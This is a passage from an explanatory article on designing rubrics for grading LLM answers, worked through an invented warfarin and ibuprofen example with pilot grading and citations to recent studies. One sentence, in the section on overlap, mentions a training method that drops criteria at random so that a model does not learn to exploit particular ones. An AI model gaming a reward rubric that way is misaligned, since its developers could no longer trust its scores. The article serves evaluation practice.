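Under the first version, a grader may well decide that a reply "meets" the criterion by not recommending aspirin, and subtract 8 points from a good answer. In the four-criterion rubric from the first section, a perfect reply would then score (20 − 8)/20 = 0.60. A reply that gave the correct warning and the reason but then recommended aspirin would score 16/20 = 0.80.

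Some benchmarks deal with this in the instructions to the grader. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains that a negative criterion is met only if the answer contains the problem. The description may also mention what a good answer would do, but only to explain where the problem comes from. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) calls negative criteria "pitfalls" and asks the judge whether each one is present, instead of whether it is "met".

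Zhang and colleagues avoid negative criteria by requiring that "yes" always means the answer is good. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that any negative criterion can become a positive one. This doesn't affect which of two answers they judge better, because they compare the answers' total weights and the change raises every total by the same amount.

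The change does matter when the score is a fraction of the maximum. As with PRBench's second formula, giving +8 to "The response does not recommend aspirin" lets an empty reply earn points and raises the score of the reply that recommends aspirin after a correct warning. Negative weights are therefore better if the score should show how bad a dangerous answer is. Either convention works if the whole rubric follows it and the grader's instructions explain it.

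### The warfarin notes, rewritten

The table applies these changes to the pharmacist's notes. As before, the notes are invented and the medical content follows NHS guidance.

| The pharmacist's note | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clear no to ibuprofen unless their doctor has OK'd it. "Use with caution" reads as a yes. | The response tells the patient not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it. Advice to "use with caution" does not count. | Positive |
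| Say why: bleeding. | The response states that taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of bleeding. "The two drugs can interact" does not count. | Positive |
| Offer paracetamol. | The response says that the patient can take paracetamol (also called acetaminophen). | Positive |
| Lowest dose that works. | The response tells the patient to take the lowest dose of paracetamol that controls the pain. | Positive |
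| Swaps the ibuprofen for aspirin. | The response recommends aspirin for the back pain. A warning against aspirin does not count. | Negative |
| Says "ask your doctor" and stops. | The response refers the patient to a doctor or pharmacist and suggests nothing for the pain. | Negative |
| What bleeding looks like. | The response names at least one of these signs of serious bleeding: blood in the urine, unexplained bruising. | Positive |
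| Get advice urgently. | The response tells the patient to get medical advice urgently if they notice signs of serious bleeding. | Positive |
| Paracetamol has limits too. | The response warns against taking more than 2 g of paracetamol (four 500 mg tablets) in 24 hours for longer than a few days. | Positive |

A layperson could now grade most replies without looking anything up, but the rubric still has weak points. The criterion on "ask your doctor" partly repeats the one on paracetamol, which the next section addresses. The list of bleeding signs contains only the two in the pharmacist's notes, so a reply that named another sign on the NHS list would fail. The pharmacist should add the other NHS signs.

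"A few days" is vague, as is the NHS guidance. Changing it to "three days" would make grading easier but would add a limit that the NHS doesn't give. It would be better for the pharmacist to decide which periods are acceptable in a reply and list them as variants.

### Whether inline examples help

Sharma and colleagues used ResearchRubrics to test the effect of wording. Three commercial research agents each wrote one report for each of the 101 tasks, and nine expert annotators graded the 303 reports. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of three model judges: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, they compared the basic criteria with versions that added a few short examples in brackets, such as a relevant study or the name of a policy.

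With the examples, macro F1 between judge and humans rose by 1.2 to 2.8 points for met/not-met verdicts and by 2.5 to 3.6 points for three-level verdicts. The gain is small, but it appeared for all three agents, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The published figures match those for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main comparison, so they probably come from that judge alone. Agreement fell sharply when a model expanded the criteria, so it also matters who adds the examples.

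Huynh, Shelby and colleagues found a less consistent effect with two older judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026). They added context and three scored sample answers to rubrics, then measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two graders rank a set of answers on a scale from −1 to 1. On essays, GPT-4o's agreement with humans rose, for example from 0.45 to 0.55 for word choice, where Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When the judges graded whether answers had followed instructions, GPT-4o's agreement barely changed (0.46 to 0.47) and Llama's fell slightly (0.45 to 0.43).

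Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the sample essays shared a question and rubric with the essays being graded, whereas the samples in the instruction-following task came with different criteria from the ones the judge had to apply. This favours examples written for the particular criterion, like the "use with caution" near miss. Huynh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which concrete examples made human raters more accurate specifically when the raters lacked relevant knowledge. Lay graders may therefore gain more from examples than these experiments with models suggest.

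### Met, not met or partly met

In the same study, Sharma and colleagues let graders mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied (for half the weight) or not satisfied. They then reduced these to met/not-met verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Macro F1 between judges and humans was 0.72 to 0.76 for the met/not-met verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 for the three-level ones, a gap of 16 to 22 points depending on the judge and the agent. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating good answers from bad ones any better.

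The size of this gap is misleading. Merging two categories removes every disagreement between them and can't create a new one, so plain agreement could not fall. The baseline for macro F1 also changes, because guessing can score up to 0.50 with two classes but only about 0.33 with three, a difference of 17 points. A fairer test would have had separate graders use each scale from the start.

Other studies support the narrower point that graders disagree about what "partly" means. In *Autorubric*'s tests, a criterion that gave credit for a partial explanation had a kappa of −0.385, because the judge tended to credit explanations that the human grader had rejected. By contrast, six of the seven criteria for a question about finding errors in another student's answer had kappas above 0.76. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports that its judges were stricter than the experts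 about whether an answer satisfied a criterion, probably because the two groups treated partial fulfilment differently. Since judges can be too generous or too strict, no standard correction will fix the problem.

Partial credit does preserve information that pass/fail grading loses. A reply with the warning "don't take too much paracetamol for long" is better than one with no warning, but both fail the criterion about 2 g. In ResearchRubrics, counting partial verdicts as failures lowered the three agents' scores by 6 to 8 points without changing their order. Losing that information may not matter for a ranking, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether a model missed a point entirely or only lacked a detail.

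Half marks are harder to justify for dangerous faults. If a reply says that aspirin might help but the patient should check with a doctor, a grader could call this a partial recommendation and subtract 4 points instead of 8. The pharmacist might want the full penalty, or none. A sentence in the criterion can specify the penalty for such cases in advance.

When degrees matter, the rubric can use a scale, and Aich and colleagues accept one from 0 to 2 if each level is defined. In a criterion about paracetamol, 0 could mean no warning about prolonged use, 1 a warning without an amount, and 2 a warning that gives the 2 g limit. Two yes-or-no criteria, one for the warning and one for the amount, would record the same information and keep each judgment simple.

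Some qualities suit a longer scale because they vary by degree, such as how similar two sentences are or how toxic a text is. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales on tests that included both of these, and found that humans and models agreed most when scoring from 0 to 5. A criterion such as "The reply names paracetamol" doesn't need a longer scale, because it is either met or not.

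### When a precise criterion fails a good answer

The more exactly a criterion describes one right answer, the more likely it is to exclude others. Outlier describes this tension between objective grading and room for different valid responses as the central difficulty of rubric design. Under the warfarin rubric, for example, a reply that suggests a heat pack and no painkillers loses the points for paracetamol, even if the pharmacist considers it good advice for this patient.

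Aich and colleagues call a criterion "rigid" if it is stricter than the question requires, for example by insisting on one tool or format when others would do. If a user asks for a program that reads a data file, the rubric should require a particular software library if the user asked for it, but not otherwise. The writer can quickly check a criterion by looking for the restriction in the question, or for a reason that any specialist would accept.

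German examination law forbids examiners from marking a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, according to *SoK*, Nagl's (2026) survey of how to grade open-ended legal answers. Courts review this in full when a candidate challenges a grade. A weakly argued solution may still earn fewer points than a strong one. Nagl proposes giving credit for the argument as well as the result, writing separate sets of criteria for known alternative solutions, and flagging any solution the rubric does not cover so that the examiner can decide. None of the automatic graders of legal answers in the survey had been tested on questions with defensible alternatives, so it is unknown how well these remedies work.

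A rubric writer can check for over-narrow criteria with a test from *Rubrics on Trial* (2026). The writer takes a good answer that does not meet the criterion and edits it to meet it. If the edit does not improve the answer, the criterion is unnecessary. In the paper's example, a question asks which of four numbers is prime, and a proposed criterion requires two steps of reasoning. One answer justifies its choice in a single step, and splitting that step in two makes the answer no better, so the criterion is unnecessary. Removing the steps from an answer that has both would make the criterion look useful, because the answer would lose its justification.

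The choice of starting answer matters because an answer that already meets the criterion will usually get worse when someone removes part of it. For the warfarin rubric, the pharmacist could take the reply that suggests a heat pack, add a sentence about paracetamol, and ask whether the patient is now better off. If so, the criterion can stay. If not, the criterion should name the treatments the pharmacist approves of and accept any of them. A pharmacist could apply "Suggests a suitable treatment", but a lay grader may not know which treatments are suitable.

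### When the fact in the criterion is wrong or out of date

Putting the correct answer in the criterion moves the risk of error from the grader to the writer, whose mistake would affect the grading of every response. A second specialist can check the facts before grading starts. Graders can also flag a criterion that seems wrong, though non-experts will rarely know enough to spot one.

Correct facts can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked time-sensitive questions in several older benchmarks and found that 24% to 64% of the stored answers, depending on the benchmark, were out of date by July 2025. Newer models tended to lose more marks because they gave current answers that the benchmark marked as wrong. These rates come from factual questions with fixed answers, so they can't be applied to rubrics, but a rubric on tax thresholds or drug guidance can also go out of date.

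An obsolete report can satisfy a criterion that leaves out the specific facts. *DREAM* (2026) compared two ways of evaluating research reports, one of which used general criteria, such as whether the report identified a relevant law. Under the general criteria, moderately outdated reports scored 50.04 for comprehensiveness and current ones scored 50.02. For a question about TikTok's legal status in the United States, *DREAM*'s own criteria included a deal from mid-December 2025 and a deadline of 23 January 2026, which an outdated report would miss. But such specific criteria soon go out of date, because a good report written after the deadline would have to cover what happened next.

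Dating the facts keeps a criterion from going out of date. A criterion should name the 2023 Nobel Prize, for example, because "the latest" prize changes every year. For other facts that change, the writer can put the date in the question ("What was the threshold in April 2026?") or begin the criterion with "As of April 2026". The writer can also record the source and when someone last checked it, so that a reviewer knows which criteria to look at when the guidance changes.

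Nagl recommends numbering the versions of a rubric and applying each correction to every answer to the same task. On a benchmark, this means regrading the models that were scored under the old version. Otherwise two models could give identical answers and receive different scores because one was graded before the correction.

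## Splitting compound criteria and removing overlap

A criterion can be precise and self-contained and still ask for several things at once. Suppose the pharmacist had put the core of the warfarin rubric into a single criterion worth 20 points: "The response tells the patient not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it, states that taking it with warfarin increases the risk of bleeding, and says that the patient can take paracetamol." If a reply gives the warning and the reason but doesn't mention paracetamol, a lenient grader marks the criterion as met because most of it is there, for a score of 1, while a strict grader gives the reply 0. With three separate criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, both graders should give the reply 16/20, or 0.80.

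Requiring every part to be present would settle this disagreement, but the score still wouldn't show which parts were missing. If a criterion has three parts, "not met" can mean any of seven combinations of present and missing parts, from a forgotten painkiller to no useful advice at all. Separate criteria also let researchers calculate kappa for each one and see where graders disagree. *Autorubric* also has the judge assess each criterion in a separate call, so that its view of one quality is less likely to affect its verdict on another. Separate calls don't reduce this influence when one criterion combines two qualities.

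Aich and colleagues call a criterion "non-atomic" if it combines requirements that graders could score separately and gives no rule for partial credit. Their example awards 10 points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging. Automatic quality checks can miss this fault. When they deliberately merged criteria, the rubric's relevance rating went up, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task.

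### How to split a criterion

1. Mark every requirement in the criterion. "And" and commas are the usual signs, but a phrase like "with reasons" can also add a requirement.
2. Try to imagine an answer that meets one requirement and not another. If no such answer is possible, they don't need separate criteria.
3. Ask the specialist whether an answer that meets only one part deserves any credit. If it doesn't, keep the parts together and state that all of them are needed.
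4. Write each remaining part as a complete statement. Repeat the drug's name, the date or anything else that a grader would otherwise have to find in a neighbouring criterion.
5. Divide the original weight among the new criteria. If each one keeps the full weight, splitting a criterion in three triples its influence on the score.

The third step avoids splitting requirements that only make sense together, such as a drug and its dose. One criterion in the warfarin rubric requires a warning against taking more than 2 g of paracetamol in 24 hours for longer than a few days. If the pharmacist split it into "mentions 2 g of paracetamol" and "mentions 24 hours", a reply that told the patient to take at least 2 g every 24 hours would earn both points. The same applies to a sum of money and its currency, or a deadline and the document that is due.

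The previous draft of the rubric had separate criteria for naming a sign of serious bleeding and for telling the patient to get urgent advice. The pharmacist now decides that neither deserves credit alone and merges them back into one. A patient who reads only the list of signs doesn't know how quickly to act, and one who reads only "get help if you are bleeding" may not realise that unexplained bruises count. A criterion containing "or" rarely needs splitting, because accepting any one of several signs is still a single requirement.

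### How far to split

Almost any criterion can be split further, so a rubric writer needs a stopping rule. PaperBench's rule was that an expert should be able to check each lowest-level criterion, or "leaf", in under 15 minutes. Under this rule, Starace and colleagues wrote 8,316 leaves for 20 papers. The shortest rubric has 69 leaves and the longest has 1,963. In the longest, 1,815 leaves check whether particular steps ran when the agent's code was executed.

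In a flat list, those 1,815 checks could outweigh everything else. PaperBench avoids this by arranging its criteria in a tree, where each weight is relative only to the weights of its siblings. If one branch has a weight of 3 and its only sibling has a weight of 1, the first branch determines 75% of their parent's score, whether it contains 5 leaves or 500. Splitting a leaf into smaller ones only divides its share among them.

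*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, gets the same effect by fixing the weight of each category in advance. The weights of its 129 criteria range from 0.08% of the total (the file extension) to 10.36% (the accuracy of the final calculation).

The 15-minute rule suits code repositories, where finding the evidence takes most of the time. It is too loose for a chatbot's reply, which a grader can read in a minute, and the 20-point warfarin criterion would easily pass it. For short answers, it makes more sense to stop splitting when each criterion needs only one judgment and the specialist would give no partial credit.

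Starace and colleagues also say that the more reliable the judge, the less finely a rubric needs to divide the task. In a small test, they merged everything below the third level of the tree and had the judge give each merged branch a score between 0 and 1. On the one submission they report, this cut the cost of grading by a factor of ten and changed the overall score only slightly. They also saw cases where merging worked badly.

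Later studies bear on the remark less directly. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked models whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or did not support another answer. Answers that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The models either judged the answer as a whole or first split the reference into separate claims and checked whether the answer covered each one, much as a grader does with a rubric. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers each, splitting helped every judge:

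| Judge | Accuracy, whole answer | Accuracy, reference split into claims | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 97.5% | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 93.3% | 21.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 86.8% | 17.0 |

The judge that was best without splitting gained the least, which fits the remark, although three models are too few to establish a trend. On another dataset, QAMPARI, all three judges were already more than 99% accurate on whole answers. Splitting made almost no difference and used 63–69% more tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for). The ASQA test also favoured splitting, because Zhang had made the incomplete answers by leaving out half of the reference's content, and a claim-by-claim check detects such omissions.

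When the models split the answer instead of the reference, they did 7 to 16 points worse on ASQA than when they split nothing. A judge can use a list of the answer's claims to find false ones, but not to find what is missing. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, treating omissions more leniently, splitting the answer worked slightly better than judging it whole. If a rubric has to catch omissions, its criteria should come from what a good answer contains, not from a particular sample answer.

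Huynh and colleagues found no reliable benefit from scoring student essays on separate criteria. For one essay question, Llama 3.1's agreement with human raters (Kendall's tau) was 0.58 on the overall score and between 0.49 and 0.56 on five separate traits. GPT-4o's was 0.44 overall, 0.45 to 0.50 on four traits and 0.36 on the fifth. The overall scores and the trait scores came from different rubrics, so the comparison is rough. The traits, such as organisation and word choice, were also broad and leave nearly as much to judgment as a single overall score.

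Some evidence also suggests that splitting can go too far. Shen and colleagues had a model write criteria for each question, then split any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers met, treating it as too broad to tell them apart. The process also removed overlapping criteria and ones that favoured a weaker model's answers. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. GPT-4o chose the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 70.0% with the expanded rubric and equally weighted criteria. Letting the process run longer reduced this to 66.3%. When the researchers gave less weight to criteria whose verdicts tended to coincide, accuracy was 73.3% and hardly changed with the longer run (73.1%). This suggests that the drop came from overlap among the extra criteria, though the equal-weight results were uneven and a shorter run had also done worse.

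### How overlap distorts the score

Suppose a 20-point rubric has two criteria worth 5 points each: "states that taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of bleeding" and "warns that bleeding is more likely if the patient combines the two drugs". One sentence in the reply earns both, so a single fact is worth half the score. Without the second criterion, it would be worth 5 points out of 15, or a third.

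Overlapping criteria can reverse the ranking of two answers. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer opening hours. A less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation happens to satisfy three overlapping criteria.

Duplicate criteria are easy to spot when they share words, as in Aich and colleagues' example of an essay rubric that gives 5 points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and writing that is "easy to understand". They are harder to spot when the words differ. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to reading two blood tests, CRP and ESR. Both indicate inflammation, so a doctor shouldn't count two raised results as independent evidence.

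Aich and colleagues suggest removing one criterion and checking what the rubric no longer covers. If only the distribution of points has changed, the criterion was redundant. The test also catches a criterion that a broader one fully covers.

Overlap does more harm when developers use rubric scores to train a model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that drops some criteria at random during training, so that the model doesn't learn to exploit particular ones. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, a requirement that appears once is absent half the time, but one that appears in three versions is absent only one time in eight (0.5³). The method therefore groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole.

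*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) keeps near-duplicate criteria. It has a model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, then deletes only exact copies. It argues that when several roles arrive at similar criteria, the requirement is probably important, and that merging the criteria would reduce its influence. The argument is reasonable, but a weight can express importance more openly than a duplicate can. If four pharmacists independently mention bleeding, the rubric can have one criterion on bleeding with a high weight, and readers can see and question the weight.

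### Redundancy and dependence

Two criteria can be closely related without being redundant. Aich and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for data in JSON, a format that programs can read. "The output is valid JSON" and "The output has the required keys" are separate checks because valid JSON can still lack a key, although an output that isn't valid JSON will probably fail both. For the same reason, a rubric for code can check both whether it compiles and whether it passes its tests.

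PaperBench shows how much information dependent criteria can add. Some of its criteria check whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code ran, and others whether the results match the paper. Matching results would in principle be enough to show that the agent had replicated the paper, but the other criteria show how far it got if it failed. In one set of runs, OpenAI's o1 averaged 43.3% on writing code, 4.5% on running it and 0% on matching results, so a rubric that tested only results would have given it the same score as an agent that did nothing.

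When requirements depend on one another, one early failure can cause all the later ones to fail. Starace and colleagues list requirements roughly in order of dependence, but their rubrics don't record which requirements depend on which. They suggest that future rubrics could include a map of these dependencies. In a short rubric, the specialist can add up what an answer would lose from one early mistake and decide whether that is fair.

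Statistics alone can't show whether two criteria get the same verdicts because they are redundant, because one depends on the other, or because both reflect the answer's overall quality. Strong answers tend to meet most criteria and weak ones tend to miss them, so verdicts on unrelated criteria often coincide. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports that an estimate of each answer's overall quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. If two criteria always get the same verdict, one may be redundant, but someone has to read both before deleting one.

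The warfarin rubric has a negative criterion for replies that refer the patient to a doctor or pharmacist and suggest nothing for the pain. It overlaps with the criteria on paracetamol, because such a reply already loses the points for naming paracetamol, for the lowest dose and for the 2 g limit. Without the penalty, the rubric would no longer distinguish a reply that offers nothing from one that suggests a heat pack. The pharmacist doesn't think that difference is worth a penalty, so the criterion is removed.

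### What splitting can break

Writers who split a criterion carelessly often copy a shared premise into several of the new criteria. Suppose a draft criterion requires the reply to say that ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding, so the patient should ask a doctor before taking it and use paracetamol in the meantime. Someone splits this into "says that the patient should ask a doctor because ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding" and "says that paracetamol is a better choice because ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding". A reply that gives both pieces of advice but not the reason fails both criteria. The solution is to make the reason a separate criterion and remove it from the other two.

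A second danger is that small criteria can together outweigh the one that matters. Yang and colleagues describe a rubric with equal weights in which a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. This can also happen with unequal weights. In the first version of the warfarin rubric, the warning about ibuprofen was worth 10 points out of 20. If the pharmacist adds four more criteria worth 4 points each, the warning is worth 10 out of 36. A reply that says "use ibuprofen with caution" and gets everything else right then scores 26/36, or 0.72, although it fails on the one thing the patient asked.

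That calculation is a useful routine check. Aich and colleagues recommend calculating, for each essential requirement, what an answer could still score if it failed only that requirement. They also compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's votes on which criteria were essential, and found that 10 of the rubrics tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. The panel consisted of five expert personas simulated by a model, so some of the disagreements may come from errors in the panel's votes.

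One remedy is to divide the points among the main parts of the answer before dividing them among criteria, as *MBABench-2.0* does. Another is to compare criteria in pairs. Yang and colleagues had a model judge which criterion in each pair mattered more, then calculated weights from the results. On six sets of paired answers with known preferences, scoring with these weights identified the better answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. Asking the model to assign all the weights at once changed accuracy by less than a point and made it worse on two of the six sets. The researchers chose two settings of their method separately for each set, which probably overstates its accuracy slightly, and they warn that in fields like healthcare the model may not know which criteria matter. A specialist could make the comparisons instead, but the number needed rises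 from 21 for seven criteria to 190 for 20.

Finally, an answer can meet a set of criteria that each test one statement and still contradict itself. A reply might tell the patient not to take ibuprofen without a doctor's approval, explain the risk of bleeding, and end by saying that one or two tablets won't hurt. It would still earn full marks for the warning and the reason. A rubric can't cover everything a reader notices about an answer as a whole, but it can include criteria for contradictions that would do harm. The pharmacist adds a negative criterion for telling the patient that they can take ibuprofen without asking a doctor.

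This criterion separates a reply that gives dangerous advice from one that avoids the question, which the positive criterion about ibuprofen can't do. It depends on that positive criterion, though, and a strict reader of PRBench's rules might call it double punishment. The pharmacist should choose the two weights together, because a reply that simply recommends ibuprofen will miss the reward and incur the penalty.

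### Checking the list for gaps

After splitting and deleting criteria, the writer has to check that the list still covers the task. In the method Aich and colleagues describe, the writer first lists what the question requires, including what the answer must contain, what it must or must not do, its format, and any qualities the question clearly implies, such as working code. The writer then checks that at least one criterion tests each item. In one of their examples, a user asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric grades only tone and grammar. Both criteria are reasonable, but a 600-word email with no subject line could get full marks.

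The rubric for the warfarin question covers whether to take ibuprofen and why. The question also implicitly asks what to do about the pain, which the paracetamol criteria cover. But the pharmacists had earlier added to the question that the pain has lasted two weeks, and no criterion tests whether the reply addresses this. The pharmacist thinks someone should look into pain that has lasted this long, and adds a criterion that accepts a referral to either a doctor or a pharmacist.

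Some requirements are implicit, such as the warning signs of bleeding, so the writer won't find them by comparing the criteria with the question. The writer can instead check that each of the specialist's original notes has either become a criterion or been left out on purpose.

### The finished warfarin rubric

The pharmacist now divides 100 points among the positive criteria and reserves 50 for the answer to the patient's question. The weights and the pharmacist's view on lasting back pain are invented, but the other medical content follows the NHS guidance.

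| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The response tells the patient not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it. Advice to "use with caution" does not count. | +50 |
| The response states that taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of bleeding. "The two drugs can interact" does not count. | +10 |
| The response says that the patient can take paracetamol (also called acetaminophen). | +10 |
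| The response tells the patient to take the lowest dose of paracetamol that controls the pain. | +5 |
| The response warns against taking more than 2 g of paracetamol (four 500 mg tablets) in 24 hours for longer than a few days. The amount and both time periods are needed. | +10 |
| The response tells the patient to get medical advice urgently if they notice signs of serious bleeding, and names at least one of these signs: blood in the urine, unexplained bruising. | +10 |
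| The response advises the patient to speak to a doctor or pharmacist about back pain that has lasted two weeks. | +5 |
| The response tells the patient that they can take ibuprofen without asking a doctor, even if it gives different advice elsewhere. "Use with caution", with no mention of a doctor, counts. | −50 |
| The response recommends aspirin for the back pain. A warning against aspirin does not count. | −40 |

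The reply that says "use ibuprofen with caution" but never mentions a doctor's approval now scores (50 − 50)/100, or 0, even though it gets everything else right. The self-contradictory reply, which gives a warning and a reason but adds that "one or two tablets won't hurt", scores (50 + 10 − 50)/100, or 0.10. It would have scored 16/20, or 0.80, under the four-criterion version in the first section.

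A reply that covers everything except whether to take ibuprofen scores 0.50. The pharmacist may find that too generous, and could raise the first weight or decide such a reply is rare enough to ignore. The pharmacist still has to complete the list of bleeding signs and define "a few days".

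## Pilot grading and revision

The pharmacist knows that the warfarin rubric still has two weak points, the short list of bleeding signs and the phrase "a few days". It probably has others that will only show up when someone grades answers with it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed people writing criteria for language model outputs and found that they needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked out those criteria by grading outputs and explaining what was wrong with the bad ones. The paper calls the way people's criteria changed as they graded "criteria drift". Participants in *iRULER* (2026) also found logical flaws in their own rubrics once they saw them applied to pieces of writing.

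Pilot grading exposes a rubric's faults before anyone relies on the scores. Without a pilot, the faults tend to emerge halfway through the real grading, when graders have already scored some answers under the old reading of a criterion. The scores are little help in spotting these faults. *RubricCraft* (2026), which tests rubrics for spreadsheet tasks, points out that nobody can tell how good a rubric is from the scores it produces.

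### The procedure

1. Collect 10 to 20 answers of varied quality.
2. Have two or more people grade all of them independently, including at least one who is not a specialist. Ask for a short reason with each verdict, and a flag on any verdict that follows from the criterion but seems wrong.
3. For each criterion, calculate how often the graders agreed and what share of the answers met it (the pass rate).
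4. Read every answer that caused a disagreement or a flag.
5. Trace each problem to the wording of the criterion, its content, or a grader's mistake.
6. Revise the criteria that have faults in wording or content.
7. Grade fresh answers with the revised rubric, and repeat if new faults appear.

Published pilots follow much the same pattern. For *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025), which evaluates AI teaching assistants, two graduate students in education independently applied a draft rubric to 20 forum responses, discussed the discrepancies and refined the wording. In *TripleGrader* (2026), a platform for grading short statements extracted from documents, graders cannot see one another's scores in the first round. The project's owner then picks statements with low or widely spread scores for discussion, and the graders score the revised versions.

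A pilot that includes more answers is more likely to find rare faults. If a fault affects one answer in ten, a pilot with 10 answers has a 65% chance of including at least one affected answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a pilot with 20 has an 88% chance.

A pilot made up only of excellent and terrible answers will make a rubric look more reliable than it is. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern arose because the same votes were used to measure both quality and disagreement, but a weaker version remained after they corrected for that.

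Grading an answer that the specialist considers ideal is also useful. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench's expert-written answers did not score highly under its own expert-written rubrics. If that happens in a pilot, either the answer is worse than the specialist thought or the rubric rewards the wrong things. An empty answer is also a useful test, because it should earn no points.

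### A pilot of the warfarin rubric

In this invented pilot, the pharmacist collects ten replies to the warfarin question. Five come from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. The pharmacist writes the other two with dangerous faults. One recommends aspirin, and the other gives the correct warning about ibuprofen but adds that one or two tablets won't hurt. The pharmacist and a layperson then grade all ten replies against the nine criteria, so each gives 90 verdicts. The table shows the four criteria that caused trouble.

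| Criterion (shortened) | Met, according to the pharmacist | Met, according to the layperson | Same verdict | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it | 6 | 4 | 8 of 10 | Two replies said "ask your doctor before taking ibuprofen". The layperson expected an explicit "don't". | Wording |
| Warns against more than 2 g of paracetamol in 24 hours for longer than a few days | 4 | 2 | 8 of 10 | Two replies said "for several days". The layperson thought that was longer than a few. | Wording |
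| Tells the patient to get urgent advice about bleeding, and names a sign | 3 | 3 | 10 of 10 | Two replies named other signs on the NHS list. Both graders failed them, and the pharmacist flagged the verdicts as wrong. | Content |
| Recommends aspirin (a fault) | 1 | 2 | 9 of 10 | The layperson overlooked the "don't" in a warning against aspirin. | Grader error |

The graders agreed on 85 of the 90 verdicts (94%), but the first criterion is worth 50 of the 100 points, so wherever they disagreed on it, that criterion alone made their scores for the reply differ by 0.50. With only ten replies, one verdict changes a criterion's agreement by 10 percentage points, so a separate kappa for each criterion is too unstable to be much use. Reading the five disagreements is quicker and more informative than calculating those kappas.

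Agreement between the graders would not have revealed that the bleeding criterion was wrong, because both applied it correctly. *TripleGrader* warns that graders can also agree because they share a misunderstanding of a guideline. The procedure therefore has graders flag verdicts as well as give them.

The pharmacist makes three changes:

- The ibuprofen criterion now accepts advice to ask a doctor before taking it. "Use with caution" still doesn't count.
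- The paracetamol criterion now says that "two or three days" and "several days" count as "a few days", and that "a week" doesn't.
- The bleeding criterion now lists all the signs in the NHS guidance.

The aspirin criterion stays as it was, since it already says that a warning against aspirin does not count.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When a non-expert and a specialist disagree on a criterion, the simplest way to find the cause is to show them the criterion and the relevant passage again. A grader who changes their verdict at once probably made a slip. If both stand by their verdicts because they read the criterion differently, its wording is unclear. If they read it the same way and the specialist still thinks the result is wrong, the problem is the criterion's content.

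When several graders make the same mistake, it usually suggests a problem with the criterion's wording. *Agreement Without Alignment* gives an example from HealthBench, a criterion that a reply meets only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, two model judges marked a reply consisting entirely of follow-up questions as meeting it. Written reasons make this kind of fault visible. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, explained correctly that the reply failed the criterion but then returned "met". The other returned only a score, so nobody can tell whether it made the same mistake.

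Once the graders have found an ambiguous phrase, the specialist has to decide what it should mean. In the same study's main experiment, rewording made the judges agree more with one another but not with human graders. The researchers therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear passages, then using a small set of human verdicts or the original instructions to decide what those passages should mean.

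Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) had experts revise the rubrics for *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, which tests models on questions about office documents. A model flagged suspect criteria, and the experts decided whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each one. The flags only determined what the experts looked at first. An independent reviewer then checked the revised rubric. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds.

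One of their criteria was "States downloads should be blocked". Its meaning was obvious next to the reference answer, but on its own it didn't say which downloads. The revised version specifies sensitive documents on devices that don't comply with the security policy. This kind of review examines only the text of the criteria and involves no grading, so it is a good way to remove obvious faults before a pilot. However, it would be very unlikely to reveal that graders would disagree about "ask your doctor before taking ibuprofen".

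### Regrading on fresh answers

The revised warfarin criteria contain phrases taken from the ten pilot replies, so the graders would almost certainly agree if they graded those replies again. Only new replies can show whether the changes work more generally. Ideally, a new layperson would replace the first, who has heard the pharmacist explain what the criteria mean.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria that experts, lay users and a model wrote before and after seeing sample outputs. Some themes became less common afterwards, possibly because the examples narrowed people's attention. The paper raises the question of how far such changes reflect better criteria and how far they are reactions to the particular outputs. A rubric writer can check the revised rubric against the specialist's original notes, in case a good criterion was dropped because none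 of the sample answers involved it.

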